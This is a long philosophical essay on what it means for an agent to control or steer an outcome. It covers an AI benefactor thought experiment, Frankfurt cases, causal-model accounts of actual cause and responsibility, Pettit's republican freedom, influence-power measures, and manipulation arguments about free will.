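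Practice rounds don't prove this, since causal theorists already accept that the predictor is reliable. But they do distinguish a predictor from a common cause. If Jones began praying on a whim, his prayers would soon stop matching the rain. If an AI's gifts still matched a person's earnings when she worked or rested for very odd reasons, the AI could not be relying on her school reports. It would need an extremely detailed model of her, and the less detailed its model is, the weaker the case that its gift depends on what she decides.

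### Does it matter why the AI gave what it gave?

The second speaker in *Free to Optimize* objects more to a gift of $1,000,000 meant to bring the person to exactly $1,999,750 than to a flat million, although the payment is the same. The first speaker finds this alarming and adds that the person would apparently have no complaint about receiving $250 if that was all the AI could give, or if it had predicted her earnings in less detail. The first speaker also asks why one-boxers, who are supposed to care only about what works, should care how the AI reached a decision that works equally well.

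Yudkowsky answers in part that people care how some things happen and not others. Someone who wants a cure for cancer doesn't mind who finds it or how, but someone who wants to make her own way in life does mind how she succeeds. An AI trying to help her has to respect that preference even if it depends on details of the AI's reasoning. He adds that the reasoning is more closely tied to the gift than the objection suggests, because an AI that wasn't calculating exactly what she needed to reach $1,000,000 would probably not have given her exactly $250.

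One reader doubted that anyone who thought it trivial how she became rich would care so much about how the AI had chosen its gift. This is a fair objection to someone who wants only the money, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky, who says he cares whether the million comes through his own efforts. Another reader asked whether a person could be better off in one of two lives that felt exactly the same from the inside, and Yudkowsky said yes. A measure of dependence can also differ between lives that feel the same. A pedestrian who presses a working button and one who presses a dead button can have identical experiences and get the same green light, even though only the working button affects the light.

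The suggestion to consider only what the AI would have done at other levels of effort explains both of the first speaker's extra examples. If she had idled, an AI with only $250 to give could not have given her more, so she would have ended the year with $250. An AI that predicted her earnings only to the nearest $100,000 would have given the same amount across a range of earnings, and within that range she would have kept every dollar she earned. Another reader would also ask whether the final outcomes would have differed in proportion to the work, which amounts to measuring the slope.

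The suggestion doesn't settle the original dispute, because "what it would have done if she had worked less" still has two readings when a helper pays on a forecast. On the first speaker's reading, the AI would still have paid $250 because it had already left, so the flat gift and the exact target both have a slope of 1. On the second speaker's reading, it would have paid more, so the exact target has a slope of 0. To choose between them we need to know how the AI made its forecast, so its reasoning matters to that extent, although its motives don't.

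A helper can avoid the dispute by choosing the gift, whether $250 or $1,000,000, without using a forecast of her effort. Her decision then affects only her earnings, and every dollar she earns is an extra dollar whether we set A or K.

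## Agents who stand ready to intervene but do not

Suppose the helper makes no forecast and pays nothing in advance. He waits until the end of the year and makes up any shortfall in the person's earnings below $1,000,000. This year she earns exactly $1,000,000, so he pays nothing and all the money in her account comes from her work. But she would have ended the year with a million however little she had earned, so her having a million does not depend on her work.

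The helper is now a *backup agent*, who would have intervened if the first agent had chosen otherwise but in fact does nothing. A helper who pays contributes money that she did not bring about, but with a backup agent everything happens just as it would in a year when she had no helper. It seems odd that a man who did nothing could take away her control over becoming a millionaire, and odder still that she could lose it without anyone else gaining it by acting. This is the main reason for doubting that control requires counterfactual dependence.

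### Jones and Black

Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) uses a case of this kind against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt begins with three men who each decide to do something before someone threatens them with a terrible penalty unless they do it. The first man never gives in to threats and ignores this one. The second panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. The third would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks the third man is fully responsible, although he would have done the same thing anyway.

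The third man arguably had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the story. Black wants Jones (not the Jones who prays for rain) to perform a certain action. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and does nothing unless he sees that Jones is going to decide against it. In that case, Black would threaten, drug or hypnotise him, or manipulate his brain directly. Readers can choose whichever method they think would leave Jones no alternative. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes.

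Frankfurt says that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because "everything happened just as it would have happened without Black's presence". Removing Black would change neither what Jones did nor why he did it, so Frankfurt sees no point in mentioning Black when we judge Jones. He concludes that being unable to do otherwise excuses people only if it is the *only* reason they acted as they did.

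As in the earner's case, Jones does everything the outcome requires, and a backup would have supplied anything missing. But the helper guarantees only the earner's bank balance, so the earner could still choose not to work all year, whereas Jones can't even decide differently because Black guarantees his decision.

Frankfurt's conclusion is also about responsibility, not control. He accepts that the action Jones performs "is not up to him". John Martin Fischer agreed in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that responsibility need not require control. Someone who thinks control requires dependence can accept all of this and say that Jones is responsible for something he did not control.

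Some critics deny that the case works. Black needs a sign of what Jones is about to decide, and Frankfurt suggests a twitch that crosses Jones's face before one decision and never before the other. If the sign guarantees the decision, people who think determinism rules out responsibility will say that Jones isn't responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided the other way after Black had relaxed, so he had an alternative. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* also says that Frankfurt's stories "will not and should not change our minds", even though its author shares the belief they are used to defend, that free will is compatible with determinism. The earner's case avoids the problem about signs because her helper waits for her results and doesn't need to know her decision in advance.

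### Guidance and regulative control

Fischer and Mark Ravizza later argued that the word "control" covers two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes their example of a driving lesson in a car with two sets of controls. Sally steers right, where the instructor wants to go. If she had shown any sign of going another way, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car right himself.

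Sally has *guidance control* of the car's turn to the right, because her own steering produced it. She lacks *regulative control*, because she could not have made the car go anywhere else. The earner likewise has guidance control, but not regulative control, over becoming a millionaire. Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility requires only guidance control.

The distinction explains why both answers about the earner sound right, but the first kind of control, guidance control, still involves a kind of counterfactual dependence, measured as if the backup were absent. For Fischer and Ravizza, an agent has guidance control only if the process that produced the act was her own and would have responded to different reasons. If Sally's hands had locked on the wheel in a seizure, the car might have taken the same turn without her guiding it. To tell the two cases apart, we have to ask how she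 would have steered if she had seen a child in the road on the right, ignoring anything the instructor would have done.

A related reply to Frankfurt is that Jones could have done otherwise in one ordinary sense. Black left his mind alone, so Jones kept his general ability to decide either way, just as Tim still knows how to drive when he is stranded in the wilderness, miles from any car. This is true, but a general ability concerns what Jones could do in other circumstances. We can't infer from it what depended on him with Black in the room, just as we can't infer from Tim's driving skills whether he will get home tonight.

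### What still depends on the agent

Describing the outcome more finely restores some counterfactual dependence. In Fischer's version of the case, Black has put a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote Republican if he shows any inclination to vote for the Democrat. Jones votes Republican without the device being triggered. He could not have avoided voting Republican, but he could have avoided doing so *on his own*. Frankfurt had already granted that whether Jones acts on his own is "in a way up to him".

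Fischer calls such leftover alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to explain why Jones is responsible. If Jones had started to lean towards the Democrat, Black's device would have taken over, and what followed would not have been Jones's own action. Defenders of the flicker answer that an alternative needn't be an action, and that it may be enough that Jones could have failed to make the choice he actually made.

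Fischer's objection has much less force in the earner's case. If she had stopped working, nobody would have taken over her body or her mind. She would have chosen and lived a year of leisure, and received a million dollars from someone else. Whether she *earned* the million and how she spent the year depended completely on her.

In John Locke's example of a contented prisoner, someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see and locks the door. The man wakes and gladly stays. Whether he stays in the room doesn't depend on him, but whether he stays willingly does, because he could have banged on the door and shouted.

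As in the top-up case, describing the outcome more finely doesn't show that having a million depended on the earner. But if she wants to have earned the million, the helper's presence doesn't make that outcome any less dependent on her.

### Holding the backup still

Lawyers often need to know what caused something that would have happened anyway. Halpern and Pearl point out in *Causes and Explanations* that if one fire burns down a house shortly before a second fire would have reached it, many juries would call the first fire the cause. This is *preemption*, in which one potential cause produces the effect first and so prevents another from producing it. Suzy's rock preempts Billy's when it shatters the bottle, and the earner's work preempts the helper's payment.

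Halpern and Pearl look for dependence after changing or fixing other parts of the situation. For example, whether the house burns down depends on the first fire if we suppose that firefighters arrived between the two fires. But the same method would make the second fire a cause if we supposed that the first had never started. The method therefore needs a rule about which suppositions to allow.

Let X = x be the supposed cause and E the outcome. Divide the variables in the model into those that make up the process leading from X to E, and all the others. Then X = x is an *actual cause* of E if it meets three conditions:

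1. X = x and E both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables such that (a) E would not happen if X had a different value, and (b) E would still happen if X kept its value x. Part (b) must remain true if we apply only some of that setting, and if we put any variables in the process back to their actual values.
3. X = x contains nothing unnecessary, so "lighting a match and sneezing" is not a cause of a fire.

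Suppose Suzy's rock hits the bottle if she throws it, and Billy's hits the bottle if he throws it and Suzy's has not hit it. Billy throws in every row below.

| | Suzy's rock | Billy's rock | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Hits | Doesn't hit | Shatters |
| Suzy doesn't throw | Doesn't hit | Hits | Shatters |
| Suzy doesn't throw, and we hold Billy's miss fixed | Doesn't hit | Doesn't hit | Stays whole |

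The last row shows a dependence on Suzy's throw that Billy's rock had masked, so her throw is a cause. The bottle would depend on Billy's throw only if we supposed that Suzy's rock never hit. Part (b) then lets us reset Billy's rock to its actual value, a miss. The bottle stays whole even though Billy throws, so his throw fails the test.

The earner passes the test as Suzy does. If we hold the helper's payment at zero, its actual value, and set her earnings to zero, she ends the year with nothing, so her work caused her to have a million dollars. In the top-up case, if we hold the AI's gift at $250, she ends an idle year with $250. This is the first speaker's answer, and it stays the same even if the AI pays after seeing her earnings. The gift passes the test too, because without it she would have been $250 short.

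*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) sets out a later version of the definition, which lets us hold variables fixed only at their actual values. Suzy and the earner still pass, but the two versions give different results in some other cases. Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it all down. The fire depends on the first match only if we suppose, contrary to fact, that the second arsonist didn't drop his. The original definition allows this and counts each match as a cause, but under the later version neither match is a cause by itself.

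The result also depends on the model. If we leave out whose rock hits and say only that the bottle shatters if anyone throws, Billy's throw also counts as a cause. Halpern and Pearl see this as an advantage, because it turns an argument about causes into an argument about which model describes the events better.

This test works well for identifying who produced an outcome, but it has an obvious drawback as a measure of steering. It finds the dependence by breaking the helper's response rule, supposing that he watched her earn nothing and kept his money, which he would not have done.

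### Grading responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes-or-no test into a score. If X = x is not a cause of the outcome, its *degree of responsibility* is 0. If it is a cause, the score is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of variables whose values we must change before the outcome depends on X. In an election that one side wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is crucial, so each voter scores 1/6. At 6–5 every vote on the winning side is already crucial. Like Abizadeh's partial efficacy, the score gives some credit for winning votes that were not decisive.

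| Case | Changes needed | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Winning voter, 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| Earner with no helper | 0 | 1 |
| Earner with one helper ready | 1 | 1/2 |
| Earner with two helpers ready | 2 | 1/3 |
| Winning voter, 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Winning voter, 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

The earner scores 1/2 if we assume that a ready helper always pays when he sees a shortfall, because the smallest change that makes her million depend on her is then to remove his readiness. If we instead allow a ready helper to see a shortfall and pay nothing, as in the test for actual causes, she scores 1. His payment is already zero, so we can hold it there without changing any value.

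Chockler and Halpern find the same thing with Suzy. She scores 1 if we allow that Billy could throw and miss even with no other rock in the way, and 1/2 if we rule this out because his aim is perfect. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gives her 1/2 even when it holds Billy's miss at its actual value, apparently because it counts variables held fixed as well as variables changed. A score of 1/2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which variables were counted.

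The score also ignores how large or how likely the changes are. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers one voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls a single vote, both on the winning side. The first scores 1. If voters may split their votes, the second scores 1/2, because the single vote would become crucial if the first voter split 500–500, which counts as one change. Likewise, a helper counts as one change whether they are certain to pay or only might.

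Adding a backup who never acts can therefore halve the earner's responsibility, whereas Frankfurt says that Black's presence does not reduce Jones's. These are different kinds of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern say they leave out intentions and alternative actions, which they think moral responsibility requires. Their score is closer to a measure of redundancy, and they suggest using it to check that no single component of a system is critical. An engineer wants low scores, since a system in which any of three components could do the job will survive the failure of any two.

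Even so, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the score qualitatively matches how people divide responsibility. People may therefore be sensitive to backups in a way that Frankfurt's argument doesn't predict, although a rough match doesn't show that they would blame Jones less because of Black.

What the agent believes calls for a separate number, the *degree of blame*, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considered possible before acting. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The man with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the earner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a helper stands ready, hers is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1, or 3/4. ("Blame" is an odd word for earning a million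 dollars, but the formula is the same for good outcomes and bad ones.)

### The master who never interferes

Frankfurt thinks we can ignore an intervener who never intervenes. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, takes nearly the opposite view of freedom. His standard example, which goes back to ancient Rome, is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with her. Pettit says she is still unfree, because she can do as she likes only as long as he is willing to let her.

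Pettit defines freedom as the absence of *domination*, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in one's choices at will. He contrasts this with the views of Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin, using Berlin's image of options as doors. In the table, another person has locked the door or holds the key.

| Situation | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door she wants to use is locked | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
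| Only a door she doesn't want is locked | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| Every door is open, but a doorkeeper could shut any of them | Free | Free | Unfree |

Berlin objected to defining freedom as being able to do what you want, because a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit objected to defining it as having open options, because they give a person little freedom if someone else could close them at will. Whoever could close them has what Pettit calls standby control. An employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions has this control even if he lets her say what she likes.

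The slave's case is the reverse of the earner's. Let C be 1 if the slave chooses to go to market, V be 1 if the master wants to stop her, and O be 1 if she gets there:

O := C × (1 − V)

The master is kind, so V is 0 and O equals C. Whether the slave gets to market depends entirely on her choice, so the probability difference is 1, the same as for a free citizen. The measure can't detect her slavery because it varies her choice while holding the master's attitude fixed. Pettit asks what would happen if the master's will changed, in which case she would stay at home whatever she chose.

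By this standard, the kind of backup the earner has matters a good deal. Pettit says that an offer she can refuse adds an option, but a gift she can't refuse reduces her freedom as a penalty would, however welcome it is. A helper who would force the money on her has removed the option of living on what she earns, while one who would let her send it back has only given her another choice. A helper with the power to stop her from working would dominate her even if he never used it.

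On the "pure negative" view, as Moen describes it, a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents her, and another person's mere power to prevent her does not make her unfree. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) discusses the challenge from two defenders of this view, Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, who argue that it explains the harms of domination as well as Pettit's idea does. One way to do this is to count the risk of interference. If the master has a 10 percent chance of turning hostile, the probability difference for the slave's trip to market falls from 1 to 0.9, and that loss of 0.1 is the harm. If the chance is zero, she has lost nothing. Pettit answers that she has two complaints, one about how likely interference is and the other about living under someone's power. The second remains however unlikely the master is to use that power.

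### Can mere possibilities dominate?

In a 2023 book, Niko Kolodny objects to Pettit that if domination requires only that others *could* interfere, everyone is always dominated. Any group of neighbours could band together and overpower one person, even if the group has never met. No law could free her, because the people who enforce the law could band together too. Kolodny calls this mistake "possibilism". He thinks we should worry about how people actually treat and rank each other, not about how badly they behave in some other possible world. Thomas Simpson had raised a related problem, which Lovett and Pettit summarise in *Preserving Republican Freedom* as the charge that a people with enough control over the state to stop it from dominating them would itself dominate every individual.

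Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, replies that Kolodny conflates two kinds of possibility. It is possible *for* the master to interfere, because he already exists, has the means and knows it, so his power is actual even if he never uses it. It is only possible *that* the neighbours will become a group with such power. Until they do, no agent has it, so the person is at risk of domination but nobody dominates her.

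Pettit holds that whether a crowd is a dominating group depends partly on what its members know. Suppose a woman walks into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate her if each of them knows that the others would back him up if he told her to leave. If they would all back one another up but none of them realises this, they have the potential to dominate her but do not yet do so.

This answers the charge that domination is everywhere, because most of the groups Kolodny imagines are not agents and have no shared knowledge of what they could do. It is less convincing about the café. One loud remark could tell the customers everything they need to know, so the woman has almost as much reason for fear before the remark as after it. Kolodny similarly says that such power is likely to come to light. Pettit accepts this but says it makes domination likely in the future without making it actual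 now. His distinction is clear, but in a case like this it reflects only a small difference in the woman's danger.

### Who produced it, and who could have changed it?

These accounts give different verdicts largely because they answer different questions.

| Case | Did the agent produce the outcome? | Would it have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise? | Could someone else have prevented it at will? |
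|---|---|---|---|
| Earner with no helper becomes a millionaire | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earner with a helper ready becomes a millionaire | Yes | No | No |
| Jones does what Black wants | Yes | No | Yes |
| Slave of a kindly master goes to market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Idler becomes a millionaire through a helper who could have refused | No | No | Yes |

Frankfurt's argument, guidance control and Halpern and Pearl's test address the first question, who produced the outcome. The other two columns cover who could have changed it. Regulative control and counterfactual dependence concern whether the agent could have changed it by choosing differently, and Pettit's account concerns whether other people had the power to change it. Chockler and Halpern's score starts from who produced the outcome and then assigns a degree based on how close the outcome came to depending on the agent.

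Halpern and Pearl describe their notion of causation as retrospective, a way to work out what caused an event when we already know all the relevant facts. A biographer who wants to know where the earner's fortune came from should use this notion, and will rightly leave out the helper. But if the earner used it to decide whether to take next year off, she would expect to end that year with nothing, when in fact the helper would step in and she would have a million dollars.

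## When outcomes depend on a choice the agent does not control or understand

Even with no backup agent, an outcome can depend entirely on a person's choice without the person steering it. Suppose a contestant has to press one of two buttons that look alike. One pays $1,000,000 and the other pays nothing, and she has no idea which is which. The difference in probability between the buttons is 1, the range is $1,000,000 and the capacity is 1 bit, the highest possible scores for two buttons with these prizes. But on average she will do no better than someone who tosses a coin.

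Small acts with large, unforeseeable effects have the same problem. The weather is so sensitive to tiny disturbances that a man who opens a window may change where a storm strikes a month later. If he could open it at any of 1,024 moments, and each led to a different pattern of weather, his choice would have a capacity of 10 bits. But he can't use that choice to steer the weather, because as far as he or any forecaster can tell, a storm is equally likely whichever moment he picks.

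Empowerment, one of the measures in bits, can reflect this ignorance. As with the woman in the hallway with her eyes shut, the contestant's empowerment is zero if we average over what she doesn't know. Labels on the buttons would raise it to 1 bit, but they would raise it just as much if the buttons gave out a red ticket and a blue one and she had no use for either.

### Counting foresight and preference

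To include what she wants as well as what she knows, we can compare her results with those of a random choice. Let V be the value of the outcome to the agent. Then

steering gain = mean(V | the agent chooses) − mean(V | a random pick from the same options)

Both averages cover everything she can't tell beforehand, such as which button pays. If she values every dollar equally, the buttons give these results.

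| Buttons | Her average | Random average | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Correct labels | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Labels that are right 80 percent of the time | $800,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Labels swapped, and she trusts them | $0 | $500,000 | −$500,000 |

The gain is also zero for the man at the window and for someone choosing among 1,024 equally good paint colours. It is negative when an agent's false beliefs reliably lead her to what she doesn't want.

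This measure shares a weakness with the range, since both depend on options that nobody would take. If we add a third labelled button that costs $1,000,000, the random average falls to zero and her gain doubles, although she still presses the same button and wins the same prize. We can avoid this by comparing the result of her choice with the result of doing nothing, but only where doing nothing has a definite result.

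The gain describes a way of choosing, so it can't be used to determine whether an agent steered on a particular occasion. A contestant who wins a million dollars by pressing one of two unlabelled buttons has a gain of zero. To see why she didn't steer, we can ask what she would have done if the million had been behind the other button, or if she had wanted to lose.

| | Million behind left button | Million behind right button |
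|---|---|---|
| No labels, presses left | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Correct labels, wants to win | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Correct labels, wants to lose | $0 | $0 |

When the options are labelled, her choice depends on where the million is, so whether she wins no longer depends on its location. Lewis required an agent's choice to depend on what she wants. Foresight also requires it to depend on what each option would lead to. We can test both counterfactual requirements by intervening on her wishes and on the wiring.

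In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky similarly defines optimisation as the ability to "squeeze the future into regions high in your preference ordering". He adds that living by one's own strength requires some understanding of how one's actions affect what happens. We can measure the squeezing in bits from the share of options that would have done at least as well as the result the agent reliably gets. With two labelled buttons the share is a half, or 1 bit. With 1,024 labelled buttons and a single prize it is 1/1,024, or 10 bits, and with the paint it is the whole range, or 0 bits. This calculation uses only the ranking of the outcomes, so it also gives 1 bit when the two buttons pay $5 and $6, where the steering gain is 50 cents.

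### Influence through learning

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Measuring Influence in Avoiding Undesired Future*, propose a measure for someone who has received a warning and wants to know what to change. The *influence power* of a variable X is

best P(success | she sets X) − average P(success | she only observes X)

Both terms assume that she makes the best possible choices afterwards. If a coin toss would otherwise determine the button press, the button's influence power is 0 without labels and 0.5 with them. These values are the steering gain as a fraction of the prize.

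In their medical example, a patient has a 50 percent chance of carrying an allergy gene. A drug cures everyone without the gene and nobody with it, and patients who don't take the drug recover 40 percent of the time. Without further information, the doctor should give the drug, which gives the patient a 50 percent chance of recovery. A skin test is positive for 90 percent of carriers and never for anyone else. If the doctor tests first and withholds the drug after a positive result, the chance of recovery rises to 68 percent. By default, doctors test 10 percent of patients, so the average chance of recovery without a deliberate decision to test is 51.8 percent. The influence power of the test is the difference between these two chances, 0.162.

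Tao and colleagues say that the test has no causal effect on recovery, because they calculate that effect as if the doctor gave the drug equally often whatever the result. If we include the doctor's response to the result, recovery does depend on the test, so the example doesn't show influence without dependence. It does show that an act can help an agent steer even if all it does is give her information. If the doctor already knows about the gene, the test's influence power falls to zero.

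Changing something can also destroy the information it carries. To put another of their examples in medical terms, suppose a rash shows with 90 percent accuracy whether a patient has the gene. If a doctor leaves the rash alone and uses it as a guide, 65 percent of patients recover. If the doctor clears it up first, only 50 percent recover, so the influence power of treating the rash is −0.15.

In three simulated tasks, decisions based on influence power succeeded more often than decisions based on average causal effects: 61 versus 51 percent, 64 versus 63 percent, and 65 versus 51 percent. The gap was small in the second task because success depended on one variable that nearly every method identified. But influence power measures what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, so it would include influence that a contestant doesn't use because she misreads correct labels.

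### When someone else shapes the choice

Suppose the contestant has correct labels and wants to lose, but only because a hypnotist gave her that wish the night before. She presses the losing button. Her choice depends on the labels and on what she wants, so she meets both added requirements, yet she seems to be carrying out the hypnotist's plan.

Let M be 1 if the hypnotist plants the wish, C be 1 if she presses the losing button, and O be 1 if she leaves with nothing:

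C := M

O := C

| | Hypnotist, M | Press, C | Leaves with nothing, O |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(M = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(C = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| do(M = 0) and do(C = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows that the hypnotist affects the outcome only through her choice, because once we fix what she presses, what he did makes no difference. The structure is the same as in the first toy program, with the hypnotist in place of the past. A helper who tops up her earnings bypasses her choice and so removes her influence over whether she has a million, while a manipulator leaves that influence intact and uses it.

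If each link in the chain fails 10 percent of the time, her press changes the probability of the outcome by 0.8, and the hypnotist changes it by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A measure of plain dependence therefore gives her more influence than the person controlling her. Tao and colleagues discuss a chain with the same numbers and point out that someone who could set the second variable directly would gain nothing by also setting the first. The hypnotist, however, can't press the button himself and has to act through her.

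### Plum and Ernie

Philosophers have discussed manipulation mostly in arguments about whether free will and moral responsibility are compatible with determinism. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument concerns Professor Plum, who decides for selfish reasons to kill someone called White. Turyn (2026) summarises the cases in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*.

1. Neuroscientists alter Plum's brain while he is deciding, which makes him reason more selfishly than he otherwise would.
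2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at birth so that he would often reason selfishly.
3. Plum's community brought him up to reason selfishly.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world.

In each of Pereboom's four cases, Plum's past and the laws of nature determine that he will kill White, and White's death depends on Plum's decision. Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters. He argues that the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible in the first three cases is that causes beyond his control determined his decision. Because this is also true in the fourth case, Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't responsible there either, and that no one in a deterministic world is responsible for what they do.

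Alfred Mele's *zygote argument* has only one manipulator, who finishes her work before the victim is born. De Marco and Cyr quote a version of it in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws and complete state of her deterministic universe to create a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. The first premise of the argument is that, because of the way Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free or responsible. The second is that his zygote doesn't differ significantly from any other in a deterministic universe. The conclusion is that determinism rules out freedom and responsibility. According to *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Mele himself does not accept this conclusion.

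Manipulation arguments start from a judgement about a particular victim, whereas the consequence argument starts from the remote past and the laws of nature. They would threaten the measure only if a manipulated person did not steer their future at all and ordinary people were no different in that respect.

### Replies

Some compatibilists accept that the victims of manipulation are responsible. Frankfurt, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, says that a manipulator may give someone a whole new character and that the person is then responsible for acting on it. He argues that circumstances we don't control shape everyone's character, so it doesn't matter whether nature or another person did the shaping. Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument by starting with the fourth case, in which Plum is an ordinary person. He argues that an open-minded person should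 start out undecided about whether this Plum is responsible and, if the cases really are alike, should remain undecided about the first.

Other compatibilists look for a difference between the victims of manipulation and the rest of us, and one possibility is the history of a person's values. Mele compares two killers. Chuck enjoys killing people, and when he was younger he deliberately trained himself to have no reservations about cruelty. Sally was one of the kindest people alive until last night, when psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, finds that the wish fits her values perfectly, and kills him. Many people hold Chuck responsible and not Sally, although the two reason in much the same way when they kill.

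Chuck's present values depend counterfactually on his earlier ones through his own thinking, but Sally's don't. If the young Chuck had cared more about kindness, he would not have trained himself to be cruel. If Sally had started with different values, the psychologists would have erased those instead, and she would still have woken up with Chuck's. The same is true of Natalie, another of De Marco and Cyr's characters, who undergoes Sally's transformation because of a freak electromagnetic storm. Since nobody manipulated Natalie, a manipulator's intentions can't explain what she and Sally both lack.

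This requirement doesn't apply to Ernie, because he had no earlier values for Diana to erase. His values developed from one another as other people's do, and nobody's first values can depend on earlier ones. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom says that Fischer draws a similar distinction. For Fischer, Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists manipulate him directly, because the process that produces his decision isn't his own, but he can be responsible when they intervene only at the start of his life.

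A second candidate is responsiveness to reasons, which Fischer and Ravizza required for guidance control. This requirement excludes a hypnotised contestant who would press the losing button even if she learned that her child needed the prize money for an operation. But Plum meets it, because Pereboom stipulates that he responds to reasons in the usual way. Presumably, Plum would have spared White if a police officer had been watching.

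Turyn replies that someone can have the ability to respond even when something prevents them from using it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although the foam keeps it from breaking, and a paramedic handcuffed to a streetlight still knows how to save a dying man. Philosophers say the foam and the handcuffs *mask* these abilities. Turyn thinks the neuroscientists in Pereboom's first case mask Plum's ability to reason, whereas determinism by itself masks nothing. A mask excuses someone only if it actually interferes and they aren't responsible for it, so Black, who never acts, does not excuse Jones.

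For Turyn, an ability consists in what a person would or might do across a range of circumstances, so this addition is also counterfactual and comes in degrees. De Marco and Cyr report a related proposal from Montminy and Tinney, who think Plum is less blameworthy in the first case because he refrains in relatively few of the nearby possible worlds where he could gain by killing someone. We could measure responsiveness this way, although the result depends on which worlds count as nearby.

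The trouble with manipulation does not seem to come from determinism either. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, whom manipulators change in much the same way as Sally, but whose next decision is undetermined. She may kill one neighbour, kill his twin, or fall unconscious, and she kills the first. Most people who excuse Sally would probably excuse Paru too, which suggests that adding randomness does not restore what the manipulators took from her.

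### Who is steering?

The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias focus on the manipulator rather than the victim. In *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, Tierney and Glick explain Deery and Nahmias's account with two men who each find a wallet containing $500 and keep the money. Danny is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and Manny is Diana's creation. Each theft depends on the thief's decision. But if bad weather were going to keep Manny at home that day, Diana would have planned differently to ensure the theft. Her decision therefore leads to the theft under a wider range of conditions than Manny's does, which makes her its *causal source*. Danny's own decision is connected to his theft more firmly than anything in his distant past.

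Diana, like the contestant with labelled buttons, adjusts her choice to the circumstances and so gets the same outcome whatever they are. A storm that changes someone's values doesn't adjust to anything, so it affects what that person does without steering them.

Tierney and Glick object that Deery and Nahmias combine two tests that can give different results. Suppose a mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin could have chosen many other methods and days, so changes in his decision predict more about the murder than changes in the boss's decision do. But the boss's money gives the assassin a reason to carry on when something goes wrong, so the boss's decision leads to a murder under more conditions. The two tests therefore pick out different people. Tierney and Glick argue that any rule for choosing between the tests either gives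 the wrong verdicts about responsibility or fails against manipulation arguments.

This is a serious problem for an account that requires a single source, but a measure of steering doesn't require one. The boss steers whether the victim dies, and the assassin steers how and when. One person's influence over an outcome doesn't have to reduce the other's, and if the assassin had refused, the boss would have had to find someone else.

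How much Ernie steers is harder to say, because Diana acts on a forecast, like the AI in the top-up case. If we intervene to change his action thirty years later, the event she wanted doesn't happen, so it depends on him. If instead his way of making decisions had led to a different choice, Diana would have foreseen this and made a different zygote, and the event would have happened anyway. On this second reading, Ernie has no influence over whether the event happens, whereas Danny has influence on both readings. The comparison assumes that such a forecast is possible, but Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that determinism doesn't imply that it is possible in any world with laws like ours.

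### Persuasion and upbringing

Most of the influence people have on one another's choices isn't manipulation. Suppose a friend tells the contestant to press the left button and shows her a wiring diagram, which she checks. Let Q be 1 if the diagram gives her a good reason to press left, and let M now be 1 if someone urges her to do so. With the friend, C := M × Q, because she follows the advice only if the diagram supports it. With a hypnotist, C := M. If the million is behind the left button, she presses it and wins in both cases. But under do(Q = 0), where the diagram no longer supports the advice, she would still press left for the hypnotist but not for the friend.

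Most influence falls between these extremes. If an advertisement would persuade 90 percent of viewers when its claims are true and 60 percent when they are false, having a good reason to buy raises the share persuaded by only 30 percentage points. But this test misses some manipulation. A salesman who tells a customer only true things, but leaves out everything that would put her off, may give her a good reason for each step and still get her to buy something she would not have bought if she had known the rest. We would also have to ask what she would have done with the missing facts.

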